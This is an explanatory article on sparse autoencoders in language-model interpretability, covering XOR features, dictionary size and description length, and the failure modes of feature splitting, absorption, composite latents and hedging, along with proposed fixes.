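*What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features?* (2024), a post by the AI safety researcher Sam Marks, gives evidence from actual language models. The XOR of two yes-or-no features is true when exactly one of them is true. For example, one feature could be whether a statement is true, and the other whether it contains some irrelevant word. A model has no obvious use for their XOR, but Rohin Shah, a researcher at Google DeepMind, had claimed that language models represent such XORs anyway. Marks ran experiments to prove him wrong, but linear probes could read the XOR in every case he checked.

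This is surprising if an activation is just a sum of feature directions. With features a and b each equal to 0 or 1, the activation would be a·d₁ + b·d₂ plus a constant. No linear probe could read the XOR from that sum. A probe's scores for "neither" and "both" would add up to the same total as its scores for "only a" and "only b", so no threshold could separate the two pairs. If a probe can read the XOR, the activation must contain something besides the two separate features.

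If every such XOR were a primitive, the network would have an enormous dictionary instead of a few parts from which it builds concepts. A thousand features form 499,500 pairs, and larger combinations would add many more entries.

A less dramatic explanation, which also came up in the discussion of the post, is that XORs are by-products of other computations. A single ReLU neuron that adds two features and subtracts 1 is active only when both are present, and

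a XOR b = a + b − 2 × ReLU(a + b − 1)

so a linear probe with access to a, b and this neuron can read the XOR exactly. Many other neurons would do as well. All that matters is that the neuron's values for "neither" and "both" don't add up to the same total as its values for "only a" and "only b". In a wide network that mixes its features, some neurons will almost inevitably meet this condition, whether or not any later layer uses the result. As with Olah's probe for "red", being able to read a property doesn't make it one of the parts of the code.

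Marks was also puzzled that probes generalise as well as they do. Suppose a researcher trains a probe for *a* on examples in which *b* is always false. In those examples *a* and *a* XOR *b* are identical, so the training data doesn't distinguish them and the probe may rely on both. When *b* is true, the XOR has the opposite value to *a*, so its contribution pushes the probe towards the wrong answer.

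How much this harms the probe depends on how strongly the model represents *a* and the XOR. Suppose *a* moves the activation by α in either direction along one axis, and the XOR moves it by β along a perpendicular axis. A probe that points from the average activation for "not *a*" to the average for "*a*" gives a score proportional to α² + β² when *b* is false, but only α² − β² when *b* is true. If the two strengths are equal, the score when *b* is true is zero and the probe fails completely. If the XOR is a quarter as strong as *a*, the score falls only from 1.06 to 0.94 (with α = 1), and the probe still works. Marks suggested that models may make basic features more salient than their combinations, which would explain why the XORs do so little harm.

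On this reading, the finding is compatible with a small set of primitives and many faint by-products, but a list of everything a probe can read would greatly overstate the number of primitives the network uses. To show that an XOR is a primitive, a researcher would have to change the activation along the XOR's direction while leaving a and b alone, and find that the model's output changes as it would if the XOR's value had changed.

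## How large should a dictionary of features be?

Researchers have to choose the number of latents in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary before they know how many features the network represents. A dictionary that is too small leaves some features without a latent of their own, while the latents in one that is too large can end up describing particular inputs instead of parts that many inputs share. The usual measures penalize a dictionary for being too small, but not for being too large.

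### Error at a given L0

Researchers usually judge sparse autoencoders by two numbers, the reconstruction error and L0, the average number of features active on each input. Lowering one tends to raise the other, so they train several autoencoders with different sparsity settings and plot error against L0. The lowest error at each L0 forms a curve called the reconstruction-sparsity frontier, and a new method counts as an improvement if its curve lies below the older ones.

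In *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues tested a new design, the gated autoencoder, which selects the active latents in one step and sets their strengths in another. They measured accuracy by replacing a language model's activations with the reconstructions and recording how much its predictions got worse. The gated autoencoders needed about half as many active latents as standard ones for comparable accuracy, even though the standard ones had dictionaries 50% larger.

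Halving L0 did not clearly make the latents easier to understand. Raters scored latents of both kinds as uninterpretable (0), maybe interpretable (1) or interpretable (2), mostly without knowing which autoencoder they came from. The gated latents scored 0.13 higher on average, with a 90% confidence interval from 0 to 0.26.

The frontier also favours large dictionaries. Extra entries can stay unused, so a larger dictionary never raises the lowest possible error at a given L0, and neither error nor L0 counts the entries. Gao and colleagues fitted a formula to the errors of autoencoders trained on GPT-4's activations. With 32 active latents, the formula gives an error of 51% of the variance for 16,384 entries and 45% for 65,536. They call comparing errors across dictionary sizes "not a fair comparison" because a larger dictionary makes low error easier to reach.

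Other tests of a dictionary check whether any single latent predicts a known property of the text and whether simple word patterns explain when a latent is active. Larger dictionaries generally did better on these tests, which suggests that the extra entries are not just memorised activations. But these tests don't account for the number of entries. A dictionary with ten near-copies of a useful latent would do as well on the first test as a dictionary with only one copy.

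An autoencoder may also use far fewer latents than its nominal size suggests. Gao and colleagues cite one with 34 million latents, of which only 12 million were active in a test on 10 million tokens. In their own experiments, up to 90% of latents went unused without countermeasures, but with them, only 7% did in an autoencoder of 16 million latents. That autoencoder still lost a lot of information. When its reconstructions replaced GPT-4's activations, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% of its computing power.

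### Features as the simplest factorisation

Researchers at Anthropic suggested counting the dictionary as well as the codes in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023* (2023), a collection of preliminary notes. They write a table of activations A as a product,

A = SD

where D is the dictionary and each row of S is the sparse code for one activation. A larger D takes more bits to describe but can make S sparser, so the total may be lowest somewhere in between. They proposed defining features as the entries of the simplest such factorisation. This would settle what a feature is and how many there are at the same time.

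They tried it on artificial data, made by randomly projecting sparse vectors into 32 dimensions. They learned dictionaries of various sizes, sorted the numbers in S and D into 100 bins, and estimated the information in both from how often each bin occurred. Dictionaries with the true number of entries gave the best trade-off between error and total information, and the plotted curves "bounced" at that size. Anthropic wrote that a similar bounce in real data would be significant evidence that there are real features to find. Bricken and colleagues' later attempt on a small language model was less encouraging, because the total information didn't track how interpretable the features seemed.

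### A message and a decoder

Ayonrinde and colleagues set a limit on the error instead of trading it off against information. This limit, a tolerance ε, can apply to either the reconstruction error or the damage to the language model's predictions. The researcher trains autoencoders of different sizes that stay within the tolerance, rounds the strengths of their latents as coarsely as the tolerance allows, and counts the bits needed to describe the latents and the decoder. The autoencoder that needs the fewest bits is the MDL-SAE.

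A sparse autoencoder would be a poor choice if short messages were all that mattered. *Understanding Rate-Distortion Performance in Distributed Transformer Inference* (2026) describes a system that splits GPT-2 small between two computers and is trained with a penalty on the number of bits sent. At one early split point, the system needs only 150 bits per token to predict text as well as the version that sends 12,288 uncompressed bits. However, the compressed code is not designed for people to read.

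Ayonrinde and colleagues therefore add a requirement that they call independent additivity. If e(z) is the explanation of a code z, and z₁, z₂ and so on are its active latents, then

e(z) ≈ e(z₁) + e(z₂) + …

A reader who understands each word in "big blue ball" can understand the phrase by combining their meanings. If latents combined the same way, a researcher could interpret each one separately, or change one and predict the effect without checking the others.

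A linear decoder adds the same direction for a latent whatever else is active, so it meets the requirement as far as the vectors are concerned. But a raw activation is also a sum of contributions from each neuron, and individual neurons are often hard to interpret. A linear decoder therefore doesn't guarantee that a person can understand each latent separately.

### What GPT-2's activations cost

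Ayonrinde and colleagues use the earlier bound, L0 × (B + log₂ D) for B bits per active value and D dictionary entries, to compare the GPT-2 autoencoder with two extremes. One sends all 768 numbers of the raw activation. The other has an entry for every possible text of 128 tokens, so exactly one entry is active at a time. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so there are 50,257¹²⁸ possible texts, and identifying one takes 128 × log₂(50,257) ≈ 1,999 bits.

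| Code | Dictionary entries | Active entries | Bits per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw activation | 768 neurons | 768 | 768 × 7 = 5,376 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 25,000 | 65 | 65 × (7 + 14.6) = 1,405 |
| One entry per possible text | 50,257¹²⁸ | 1 | 1 × (7 + 1,999) = 2,006 |

For the last row, Ayonrinde and colleagues print 13,993 bits because they multiply 7 by 1,999 instead of adding. The correct sum, 2,006 bits, is still higher than the autoencoder's figure but well below the raw activation's. The extremely sparse code is therefore much less wasteful than the paper suggests, at least if its dictionary does not have to be stored.

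The bound also overestimates the bits needed to identify the active entries, because it includes bits for their order, which doesn't affect their sum. *Structuring Sparsity* counts only the number of ways to choose the active entries. Identifying 65 active entries out of 25,000 then takes about 648 bits instead of 950, which lowers the autoencoder's total to about 1,100 bits.

A larger problem is that the codes in the table don't have the same accuracy. The autoencoder explains 93% of the variance, while the raw code loses only what rounding removes. Rate-distortion theory gives a limit for a fairer comparison. A code that may lose 7% of the variance needs at most

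½ × log₂(1 / 0.07) = 1.92 bits

per number if it packs many activations together ideally, or about 1,470 bits for 768 numbers. Simple rounding would need somewhat more, and a code that exploits correlations between neurons would need less. At equal accuracy, the autoencoder's advantage over a dense code may therefore be small, or absent, rather than almost fourfold.

Leaving out the bits needed to store the dictionary matters most when the dictionary memorises its data. If a dataset has a billion activations and the dictionary has one entry for each, identifying an entry takes only 30 bits, far fewer than the autoencoder needs. But each entry takes another 5,376 bits to store and is used for only one token, so the total is about 5,406 bits per token, slightly more than sending the raw activations. Ignoring storage is therefore safe only if the dictionary doesn't grow with the data. Testing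 on new text also reveals memorisation, because the stored entries won't match the new activations.

Zhao and colleagues' proposed penalty on dictionary use is only a rough substitute for this missing term, because it doesn't depend on how many bits are needed to store an entry's direction.

Leaving out the dictionary's storage makes more sense if the receiver already has the dictionary. *Post-Hoc Sparse Coding of Latent Communication Between Vision-Language Model Agents* (2026) uses the same formula for messages that AI agents send each other as vectors instead of text. With 4,096 entries, each index takes 12 bits, so identifying 16 active entries takes 192 bits for each position in the message, plus the bits for their strengths. The uncompressed vector at each position takes 16,384 bits (512 numbers of 32 bits each).

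### Strokes, fragments and whole digits

Ayonrinde and colleagues tried the full procedure on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. They trained autoencoders of different sizes to the same error on test images and rounded each active value to roughly 5 bits. They calculated the description length from how often each latent took each value. This is more precise than the bound because it accounts for how few bits are needed to encode a latent that is almost always off.

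The smallest dictionaries needed many active latents, and most of the bits went to encoding their strengths. The entries were small fragments that could belong to almost any digit. The largest dictionaries needed few active latents but many bits to identify them, and their entries looked like whole digits from the dataset. A dictionary of intermediate size gave the shortest description, and its entries were mostly strokes that several digits could share.

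This is the best evidence that counting bits can find reusable parts where minimising L0 would not. At the same error, minimising L0 alone would have selected the dictionary of whole digits. But the experiment used images that people already think of as combinations of strokes, and the researchers judged the entries by eye. They also tested only one tolerance. The best size could be different at a stricter tolerance, because small differences between strokes would then matter.

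Researchers can decide how much error to tolerate based on the task the activations are used for. *Structuring Sparsity* did this for DINOv3, an image model, by rounding its activations more and more coarsely until performance suffered. Image classification and segmentation worked almost normally with 80% of the variance preserved, while depth estimation needed about 90%. The right dictionary size can therefore differ between tasks, even for the same layer.

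### When does a combination deserve its own entry?

A larger dictionary can include entries for combinations of existing features. The table shows when this is useful in Ayonrinde and colleagues' earlier example, which compares a dictionary of two entries (A and B) with one of three (A alone, B alone and both). Each property is present on 10% of inputs. Both are present on 1% of inputs in the first case, where the properties are independent, and on 8% in the second.

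| Both present | L0, two entries | L0, three entries | Bits, two entries | Bits, three entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of inputs | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.938 | 0.954 |
| 8% of inputs | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.938 | 0.685 |

The third entry lowers L0 in both cases, but it lowers the number of bits only in the second. The two dictionaries use the same number of bits when both properties are present on about 2.5% of inputs, which is 2.5 times the rate expected by chance.

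The result depends on coding each latent separately, as independent additivity requires. If A and B are independent, separate codes for them are already as short as possible. The three-entry dictionary wastes 0.016 bits because its codes don't use the fact that only one entry can be on at a time. When A and B usually occur together, the two-entry dictionary wastes far more because its codes don't use their correlation. The shortest possible code for the pair then takes 0.680 bits, and the three-entry dictionary comes close to that.

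*The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello, 2026) studies the same choice when the dictionary has too few entries for all the features. It measures the size of a representation by L0 instead of bits and doesn't count the size of the dictionary. In one case, there are three features, A, B and C, but only two entries. One entry represents C, and the other can represent either B alone or A and B together. The joint entry gives a lower error if B occurs with A more often than without it.

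Two independent features meet this condition if each is present 60% of the time, because B then occurs with A 60% of the time. A joint entry misreads them only when exactly one is present, which happens on 48% of inputs, whereas an entry for B alone would miss A on 60% of inputs. Merging independent features saves no bits, but it can reduce errors when entries are scarce. If each feature is present less than half the time, though, the condition requires them to occur together more often than chance.

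### Trees and blocks

A dictionary can also save bits if its entries follow rules about which of them can be active together. Ayonrinde and colleagues use "animal" and "bird" as an example. Suppose 10% of inputs involve an animal and 2% involve a bird. An ordinary sparse autoencoder can keep L0 low by using one latent for birds and another for all other animals. In a tree code, the sender first states whether there is an animal and, only if there is, whether it is a bird, which is true for 20% of inputs with an animal.

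| Code | L0 | Bits per input |
|---|---|---|
| "Bird" and "other animal" | 0.10 | 0.544 |
| "Animal" and "bird", coded separately | 0.12 | 0.610 |
| "Animal", then "bird" if needed | 0.12 | 0.541 |

The tree code uses the fewest bits even though its L0 is higher. Ayonrinde and colleagues give its L0 as p_A + p_B|A, which would be 0.10 + 0.20 = 0.30 here. The second term should be p_B, because the bird latent is active on only 2% of all inputs. The correct L0 is therefore 0.12, which is still above 0.10, so their conclusion that L0 never favours the tree holds.

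With features this rare, the tree is only 0.002 bits shorter than the code with "other animal". Its main benefit is that "animal" can keep its general meaning with almost no extra bits. An ordinary dictionary needs 0.07 more bits to keep "animal" active for birds, and a training objective that rewards low L0 favors excluding birds from "animal".

A block of directions follows a similar rule, because one index activates all of them. Choosing 16 blocks of three directions each from 8,192 blocks takes about 164 bits, while choosing the same 48 directions individually from 24,576 takes about 497. Both codes also include 48 numbers, one for each direction, so the block code is about 333 bits shorter if the blocks fit the data. If only one direction in a block is useful, though, the other two numbers are wasted.

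*Structuring Sparsity* tested block dictionaries on artificial data made by adding up points on lines, circles, spheres and similar shapes. They recovered 93% to 97% of the variance of each part of the sum, while an ordinary sparse autoencoder recovered 53%. On DINOv3's activations, blocks typically used about three dimensions even when they were allowed 16.

The number of entries in a dictionary depends on what counts as an entry. In the image model InceptionV1, earlier researchers had found neurons and latents that each respond to curves in a narrow range of orientations. A single block of several directions later covered all the orientations and captured their circular arrangement. A dictionary of single directions can always divide that circle more finely, so its size depends as much on the chosen resolution as on the number of things the network represents.

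### Evidence from language models

The MNIST experiment has apparently not been repeated on a language model, with dictionaries of different sizes compared by description length at the same error. Gao and colleagues' formula allows a rough estimate, though. For GPT-4's activations, a dictionary of 65,536 entries with 32 active latents has the same predicted error as a dictionary of 16,384 entries with about 93. At 7 bits per value, the bound gives

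32 × (7 + 16) = 736 bits for the larger dictionary

93 × (7 + 14) = 1,953 bits for the smaller one

The larger dictionary shortens messages by about 1,200 bits per token. GPT-4's layer width isn't public, but even if it were 10,000, storing the extra entries would take about 3.4 billion bits. The shorter messages would offset that within three million tokens, far fewer than the 40 billion Gao and colleagues used to train their largest autoencoder.

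On this estimate, the larger dictionary is better by bit count as well as by L0. Doubling it again would add one bit for each active latent, or 32 bits per token. Each active latent would then take 24 bits, so the doubling would save bits if it made at least two of the 32 unnecessary. Description length limits dictionary size only weakly when there is a lot of data, and dictionaries of this size may still be well below the limit. The estimate relies on a fitted curve and an assumed precision, and coding the latents by their actual frequencies could change it.

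The researcher also needs to know whether the extra entries are easier to interpret, which is hard to measure. Mencattini and colleagues checked nine common interpretability scores on autoencoders for Gemma, a family of language models from Google. Their theory implies that relaxing the limits on L0 and error can only make the purest possible dictionary, in which each entry represents one concept, purer. They therefore compared pairs of autoencoders in which one was at least as good as the other on both L0 and error and better on at least one, and expected that one to score worse on interpretability.

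None of the scores clearly followed this pattern. For one group of autoencoders, the score that has a language model explain the latents and test its explanations showed the opposite pattern in 89% of pairs. Mencattini and colleagues conclude that such scores may be unreliable. But their theorem describes the purest dictionary possible within given limits, and a trained autoencoder may be far from it. An autoencoder with a larger dictionary or better training could have lower L0, lower error and purer entries than another. The mismatch between the scores and the theoretical trade-off could therefore come from bad scores or from pairs of autoencoders that the theorem doesn't rank.

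## What goes wrong when only sparsity is rewarded?

Training a sparse autoencoder lowers its reconstruction error and the activity of its latents, but the loss doesn't measure whether a latent represents the same thing on every input. The loss can therefore be low even when the latents are misleading. A latent may represent only part of a feature, fail to activate on some inputs that contain the feature, or respond to a combination or mixture of several features.

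### Splitting

Feature splitting occurs when a larger dictionary replaces one latent with several narrower ones. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) cite an example from Bricken and colleagues' small language model. The smaller dictionary had one latent for base64, a way of writing binary data as ordinary characters, while a larger one had three, for letters, digits and encoded ASCII text.

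Splitting a latent into narrower ones can lower the reconstruction error without adding active latents. A single latent for all base64 text adds the same direction every time, so it can't capture how kinds of base64 text differ. Narrower latents can each have a direction that fits one kind, and only one of them has to be active at a time.

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, looked for splits in Gemma Scope, a public collection of autoencoders for Google's language model Gemma 2 2B. They used the first letters of words, for which the right answer is always known. One dictionary of about 16,000 entries had a latent for tokens starting with a lowercase "l" and another for those starting with an uppercase "L". To find such pairs automatically, they trained linear probes that could use only a few latents and measured their F1 scores, which are high only if a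 probe has few false alarms and misses few cases. Adding a second latent clearly improved the score for "L" but hardly changed it for "N". Splits were more common in sparser autoencoders.

This kind of split does little harm, because both latents are easy to recognise and a researcher can simply add them together.

### Absorption

Absorption is harder to notice. In another Gemma Scope dictionary, Chanin and colleagues found a latent that seemed to detect tokens starting with "S", with an F1 score of 0.81. It was active on most such tokens but not on "short", where a different latent, active on variants of that word, was active instead. This second latent's direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the "starts with S" direction, about a fifth of the main latent's. But it was about five times as active on this token, so it contributed a similar amount of "starts with S".

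Setting the "short" latent to zero greatly weakened the model's preference for the correct letter. The effect was no longer significant when the researchers first removed the "starts with S" component from the latent's direction. The network therefore still represents that "short" starts with S, but this information is in the dictionary's "short" latent instead of its "starts with S" latent.

Chanin and colleagues show why the loss favours this arrangement. Let f₁ be the direction of a general feature ("starts with S") and f₂ the direction of a specific one ("short"), which occurs only together with the general feature. The directions are perpendicular and have length one, and each feature has strength 1 when present. A number δ between 0 and 1 sets the degree of absorption:

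z₁ = ReLU((f₁ − δf₂)·x)

z₂ = ReLU(f₂·x)

x̂ = z₁f₁ + z₂(f₂ + δf₁)

If only the general feature is present, x = f₁, so z₁ = 1, z₂ = 0 and the reconstruction is exact. If both are present, x = f₁ + f₂, so z₁ = 1 − δ and z₂ = 1. The reconstruction is then

(1 − δ)f₁ + f₂ + δf₁ = f₁ + f₂

which is also exact. The error is zero for every δ, but the activations add up to 2 − δ instead of 2 whenever both features are present. Suppose that out of 100 inputs, 20 contain only the general feature, 5 contain both and 75 contain neither. The activations then total 20 + 5 × (2 − δ), which falls from 30 without absorption to 25 with full absorption.

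Chanin and colleagues trained a small autoencoder on artificial features with these frequencies, plus two unrelated features. It learned the absorbed solution, but when all the features were independent, it recovered each one correctly.

The proof covers only one family of solutions, so a better solution may exist outside it, and gradient descent may not always end up inside it. The direction f₂ + δf₁ also grows longer as δ increases, whereas many autoencoders keep every direction at length one. With that constraint, z₂ has to rise to √2 under full absorption, and the total still falls, but only from 30 to 27.1. If the penalty counts active latents instead of adding up their strengths, absorption brings no gain until it is complete, because both latents stay active for any δ below 1.

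The proof also assumes fixed strengths and a perfect hierarchy. If the general feature varies in strength, one latent can't reproduce every combination of the general and specific features' strengths. In a toy experiment with varying strengths, the general latent activated at 0.22 instead of 1 when both features had full strength, and switched off when the general feature's strength dropped to 0.75. If the specific feature sometimes occurs alone, the absorbed solution wrongly adds some of the general feature, with an error of δ² each time. The sparsity penalty falls in proportion to δ, so a little absorption still lowers the loss. Chanin and colleagues found weak absorption when the specific feature occurred alone 5% of the time.

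The absorption rate measures how common absorption is in language models. It is the number of tokens that show absorption divided by the number that a linear probe classifies correctly. To count as absorption, a token must be one that the probe classifies correctly but that all the latents for the letter miss. Another latent must also have a much larger effect on naming the letter than any other, and point at least slightly in the probe's direction.

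"A is for Absorption" found absorption in every autoencoder it tested, including hundreds from public collections, and the rates were higher for larger dictionaries and sparser codes. Its measure probably misses many cases, since it ignores absorption shared among several latents and cases where the main latent is still weakly active. The measure also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, because by then the model has copied the word's first letter to a later position in the text. The paper measured absorption only on a spelling task, so it may be more or less common for other kinds of features.

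Absorption matters most when someone takes a latent's inactivity as evidence that a concept is absent. For example, a latent that appears to detect deception could fail to activate on some deceptive texts, and nobody would discover this by looking at the texts on which it is most active.

### Composite latents

Rewarding sparsity can also favour a latent for a combination of unrelated features. Leask and colleagues give an example with three colours and three shapes, where the choice between names and attribute words is the same as it was for the 100 objects. A blue square activates two entries in a dictionary of six attributes but only one in a dictionary of nine combinations, and both dictionaries reconstruct it exactly. If the directions have length one, the sum of the activations also falls from 2 to √2.

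Composite latents make the code sparser even when colour and shape are independent, so they can arise without a hierarchy or a correlation. They also remove the general latents. After absorption, a researcher can still find a latent for "blue", though it has gaps, but in the nine-entry dictionary "blue" exists only as a pattern shared by three latents.

No dictionary has room for most combinations, so composite entries, such as the extra one for the red square, should be most likely for combinations that occur often.

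### Hedging

Using a small dictionary to avoid these problems can create another. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) shows that if a dictionary has too few entries, its latents mix in parts of correlated features that have no entry of their own. The reconstruction error causes this mixing, not the sparsity penalty.

Suppose an autoencoder with only one latent is trained on the same 100 inputs, of which 20 contain only the general feature and 5 contain both. If the latent's direction is exactly that of the general feature, it misses the specific feature on 5 inputs, for a total squared error of 5. Tilting the direction about 13 degrees towards the specific feature adds an error of 0.05 on each of the 20 inputs but reduces the error on each of the other 5 from 1 to 0.55. The total falls to 3.8, its minimum. This direction contains 0.24 times as much of the specific feature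 as of the general one. When Chanin and colleagues trained a one-latent autoencoder on features with these frequencies, they found a ratio of about a quarter.

This is a gradual version of the joint entry in Mencattini and colleagues' example, where one entry represents two features because there aren't enough entries for both. A sparsity penalty doesn't prevent the tilt here, because the tilt doesn't activate the latent on any additional inputs. If the specific feature can also occur alone, the tilt does cause extra activity, and in one toy experiment a strong enough penalty removed the mixing. When the features occurred together less often than chance, the latent included a negative amount of the missing feature, and the penalty didn't help. When they were independent, the latent was correct, but the decoder's constant offset included the missing feature at its average strength.

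The true features of a language model are unknown, so Chanin and colleagues measured hedging indirectly. They added 64 latents to a trained autoencoder and continued training it, and they also trained a copy without the new latents on the same text. If the old latents contained parts of the features that the new ones represent, the old latents' directions should shift as they lose those parts. They measured how far the old directions moved along the new ones, minus the movement expected along random directions.

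In tests on Gemma 2 2B with dictionaries of 128 to 65,536 entries, hedging was much stronger at 4,096 entries and below, but every autoencoder showed some. Shrinking a dictionary to reduce absorption is therefore likely to increase hedging.

### When one general latent costs less than several specific ones

Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, calculate when it is cheaper to describe a family of items, such as apples, bananas and pears, with a single latent for "fruit". They give each item the direction

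uᵢ = v + αrᵢ

where v is the direction of the family and rᵢ is what distinguishes item i. All of these directions have length one and are perpendicular to each other, and α sets how strongly the items differ. If k items are present, the activation is

x = kv + α(r₁ + r₂ + … + r_k)

Suppose each active latent costs a penalty λ. A separate latent for each item reproduces x exactly and costs λk. A single latent for v costs λ, but it misses k perpendicular pieces of length α, which adds an error of α²k. The single latent is cheaper if λ + α²k < λk, or

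λ > α²k / (k − 1)

With α = 0.5, the threshold is 0.50 for two items and 0.28 for ten. It keeps falling towards 0.25 as the number of items, k, grows, because the single penalty for the family latent is spread over more items. With only one item present, using the family latent never lowers the loss, so the loss favours splitting for items that appear one at a time.

A dictionary could also keep the family latent and add latents for what distinguishes some items. Zhang and colleagues show that at any λ, at least one of the other two options has a loss as low as this mixture's or lower.

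They tested the threshold on artificial data with 30 combinations of family size and α. The predicted threshold was within 15% of the observed one every time, but this test only compared the loss of the two options on each input. It confirms that the formula works when k varies between inputs, but not that training follows it. When they trained autoencoders on 16 of the combinations, the switch occurred about where predicted in 12. In the other four, all with families of 16 items, the dictionaries kept the family latent alongside latents for individual differences. The trained autoencoders all had a fixed limit on active latents instead of a penalty λ, so this was only an approximate test of the formula.

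Zhang and colleagues call the use of a family latent "absorption", but they mean almost the opposite of what Chanin and colleagues mean. In HiPACE, the general latent remains and the specific ones disappear, which increases the error. In the "short" example, the specific latent remains but the general "starts with S" latent doesn't activate on that word, and the error doesn't change. This second kind of absorption has no threshold like the one in HiPACE, because any positive penalty favors it in the simple case. The HiPACE formula therefore can't predict when it will occur.

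Zhang and colleagues ran tests on a real language model, Pythia-160M, using families from WordNet, a database of word meanings. For each family, they compared how well the dictionary matched the general direction and the specific ones. The differences followed the predicted order, including on families held back for a final test, and randomly assembled families didn't reproduce the result. However, the researchers developed this measure after finding that family size dominated the one they had originally registered. Adding the general direction to the model's activations also had about the same effect as adding a specific one. The tests are evidence of some family structure, but not of a separate latent for the general concept.

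Zhang and colleagues also rule out hedging because their latents' encoder and decoder directions are similar. But Chanin and colleagues found that hedging changes both directions in the same way, so hedging would also produce this similarity.

### Is there one true dictionary?

Bricken and colleagues conjectured that a large enough dictionary might recover a network's true features. Leask and colleagues call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (none of its units breaks down into smaller ones). They tested completeness and atomicity on autoencoders with 768 to 98,304 latents, all trained on the same layer of GPT-2 small.

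Stitching tests whether a smaller autoencoder is complete by adding latents to it from a larger one. If adding a latent lowers the reconstruction error, the latent carries information that the smaller autoencoder lacked. If the error rises, the smaller autoencoder already represented that information, and the reconstruction now includes it twice. Trying every combination would take too long, so the method classifies a latent as novel if its cosine similarity with every latent in the smaller autoencoder is below 0.7.

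Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest dictionary, 657 had no counterpart in the dictionary of 768. One of them responded to "make sure". The smaller autoencoder's error exceeded the larger one's by 0.77 when this latent was active and by 0.48 when it was inactive. Adding the latents without counterparts and swapping the others in groups turned each dictionary into the next larger one, and the error fell on average along the way. The smaller dictionaries were therefore missing information, and no size appeared to be complete, since even the last doubling, to 98,304 latents, lowered the error by about 6%.

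Researchers tested whether a sparse autoencoder's latents are atomic by training a second sparse autoencoder on their directions. This meta-SAE described 49,152 latents with a dictionary of 2,304 meta-latents, using about four for each latent. A latent for Albert Einstein broke down into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German things, electricity and words starting with a capital E. The meta-latents for a rugby latent included ones for sports, references to Ireland and words starting with R. The meta-latents resembled the latents of a small autoencoder trained directly on GPT-2's activations, which suggests that many latents in the large dictionary combine things that a small dictionary represents separately.

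The researchers also gave a language model descriptions of a latent's meta-latents and asked it to pick the latent from five options. It was right 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The four wrong options were random, though, so descriptions that only roughly matched the latent were often enough to identify it.

The meta-SAE's decompositions also explained only 55% of the variance in the latents' directions, and the rest could be noise or whatever distinguishes Einstein from other famous German scientists. Since the meta-SAE is itself a sparse autoencoder, its dictionary can also contain splits and composites. Absorption would produce the spelling components, because an "Einstein" latent that fires in place of a "starts with E" latent has to include that latent's direction. A latent that breaks down into parts may therefore be a real feature with an absorbed one added to it.

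These results are consistent with two interpretations of splitting. The narrow latents may be the real features, and the broad latent in a small dictionary only an average of them. Alternatively, the narrow latents may be combinations of a smaller set of basic features, so that a larger dictionary adds more combinations but no new features.

A dictionary can represent uppercase and lowercase letters with 52 latents (one for each letter in each case) or with 28 (26 for letters and two for cases). If "L" differs from "l" in the same direction as "N" differs from "n", the network probably has a shared feature for uppercase, and the 52 latents are composites. If each pair differs in its own way, the 52 latents are better candidates for real features. Researchers could test this by changing a letter's activation along the shared direction and checking whether the model then treats it as uppercase,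 whichever letter it is. Counting bits can show which dictionary gives the shorter description, but not which parts the later layers use.

Each reading could be right for some latents. The "make sure" latent seems to add something new, while the Einstein latent looks at least partly composite. Neither reading fits a continuous property, such as the orientation of a curve.

Latents are unique only if autoencoders trained from different random starting weights find the same ones. Shi and colleagues list instability across these random seeds as a problem with sparse autoencoders. Zhang and colleagues write that independently trained autoencoders break down the same activations inconsistently. They cite Leask and colleagues, whose main experiments compare dictionaries of different sizes and so don't isolate the effect of the seed.

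We should expect some disagreement between seeds even if every learned latent matches a real feature. If a network has three equally common, independent features and a dictionary has only two entries, any two of the features work equally well, and which two it learns depends on the starting weights. Stitching could distinguish this from a less benign kind of disagreement. If adding a latent from one seed's dictionary to another's lowers the error, the two dictionaries contain different features. If the error rises even though no single latent matches the added one, the dictionaries divide the same information differently.

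Leask and colleagues leave open the possibility that canonical units exist. They studied two fairly small language models and did not test very large dictionaries. They recommend trying several dictionary sizes and choosing the one that suits the task.

### Changing the loss or the structure

Researchers have tried to prevent absorption by adding a penalty for it to the loss, or by changing the autoencoder so that absorption can't occur. The table compares two solutions for the same 100 inputs, where all directions have length one. The last two rows show quantities that newer methods use.

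| Total over 100 inputs | Features kept separate | Full absorption |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction error | 0 | 0 |
| Active latents | 30 | 25 |
| Sum of activations | 30 | 27.1 |
| Error with only the general latent available | 5 | 10 |
| Cross-sample penalty | 7.2 | 7.6 |

Matryoshka SAEs reconstruct each activation several times, first with a small group of latents and then with larger groups that include the smaller ones. The loss adds up these reconstruction errors. If the smallest group contains the general latent "starts with S" but not the latent "short", no other latent in the group can correct the error when the general latent fails to fire on the word "short". In the example, that error is 10 instead of 5, so keeping the general latent active lowers the loss.

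Chanin and colleagues found that Matryoshka SAEs reduce absorption but show more hedging. Hedging increases because the smallest group works like a very small dictionary. Tilting the general latent towards the specific one would lower the error from 5 to 3.8. They also found that adjusting each group's weight in the loss improves the balance between absorption and hedging but eliminates neither. *C2R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adds that the nested structure makes the full reconstruction less accurate.

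*Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) introduces an SAE that assigns specific latents to general parent latents and lets a child be active only if its parent is. If "short" is a child of "starts with S", then "starts with S" must be active whenever "short" is, although the parent's activation can still be weak. During training, the method moves inactive children to parents whose inputs have a large total error.

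Two latents can be active together without being related. Cao and colleagues found a latent for expressions of time, such as "today" and "morning", that was also weakly active whenever another latent responded to "Republican" or "Democrat". They therefore also require the directions of both the parent and child latents to resemble the direction of the child's concept, and they train for this with a nested loss like the one in Matryoshka SAEs.

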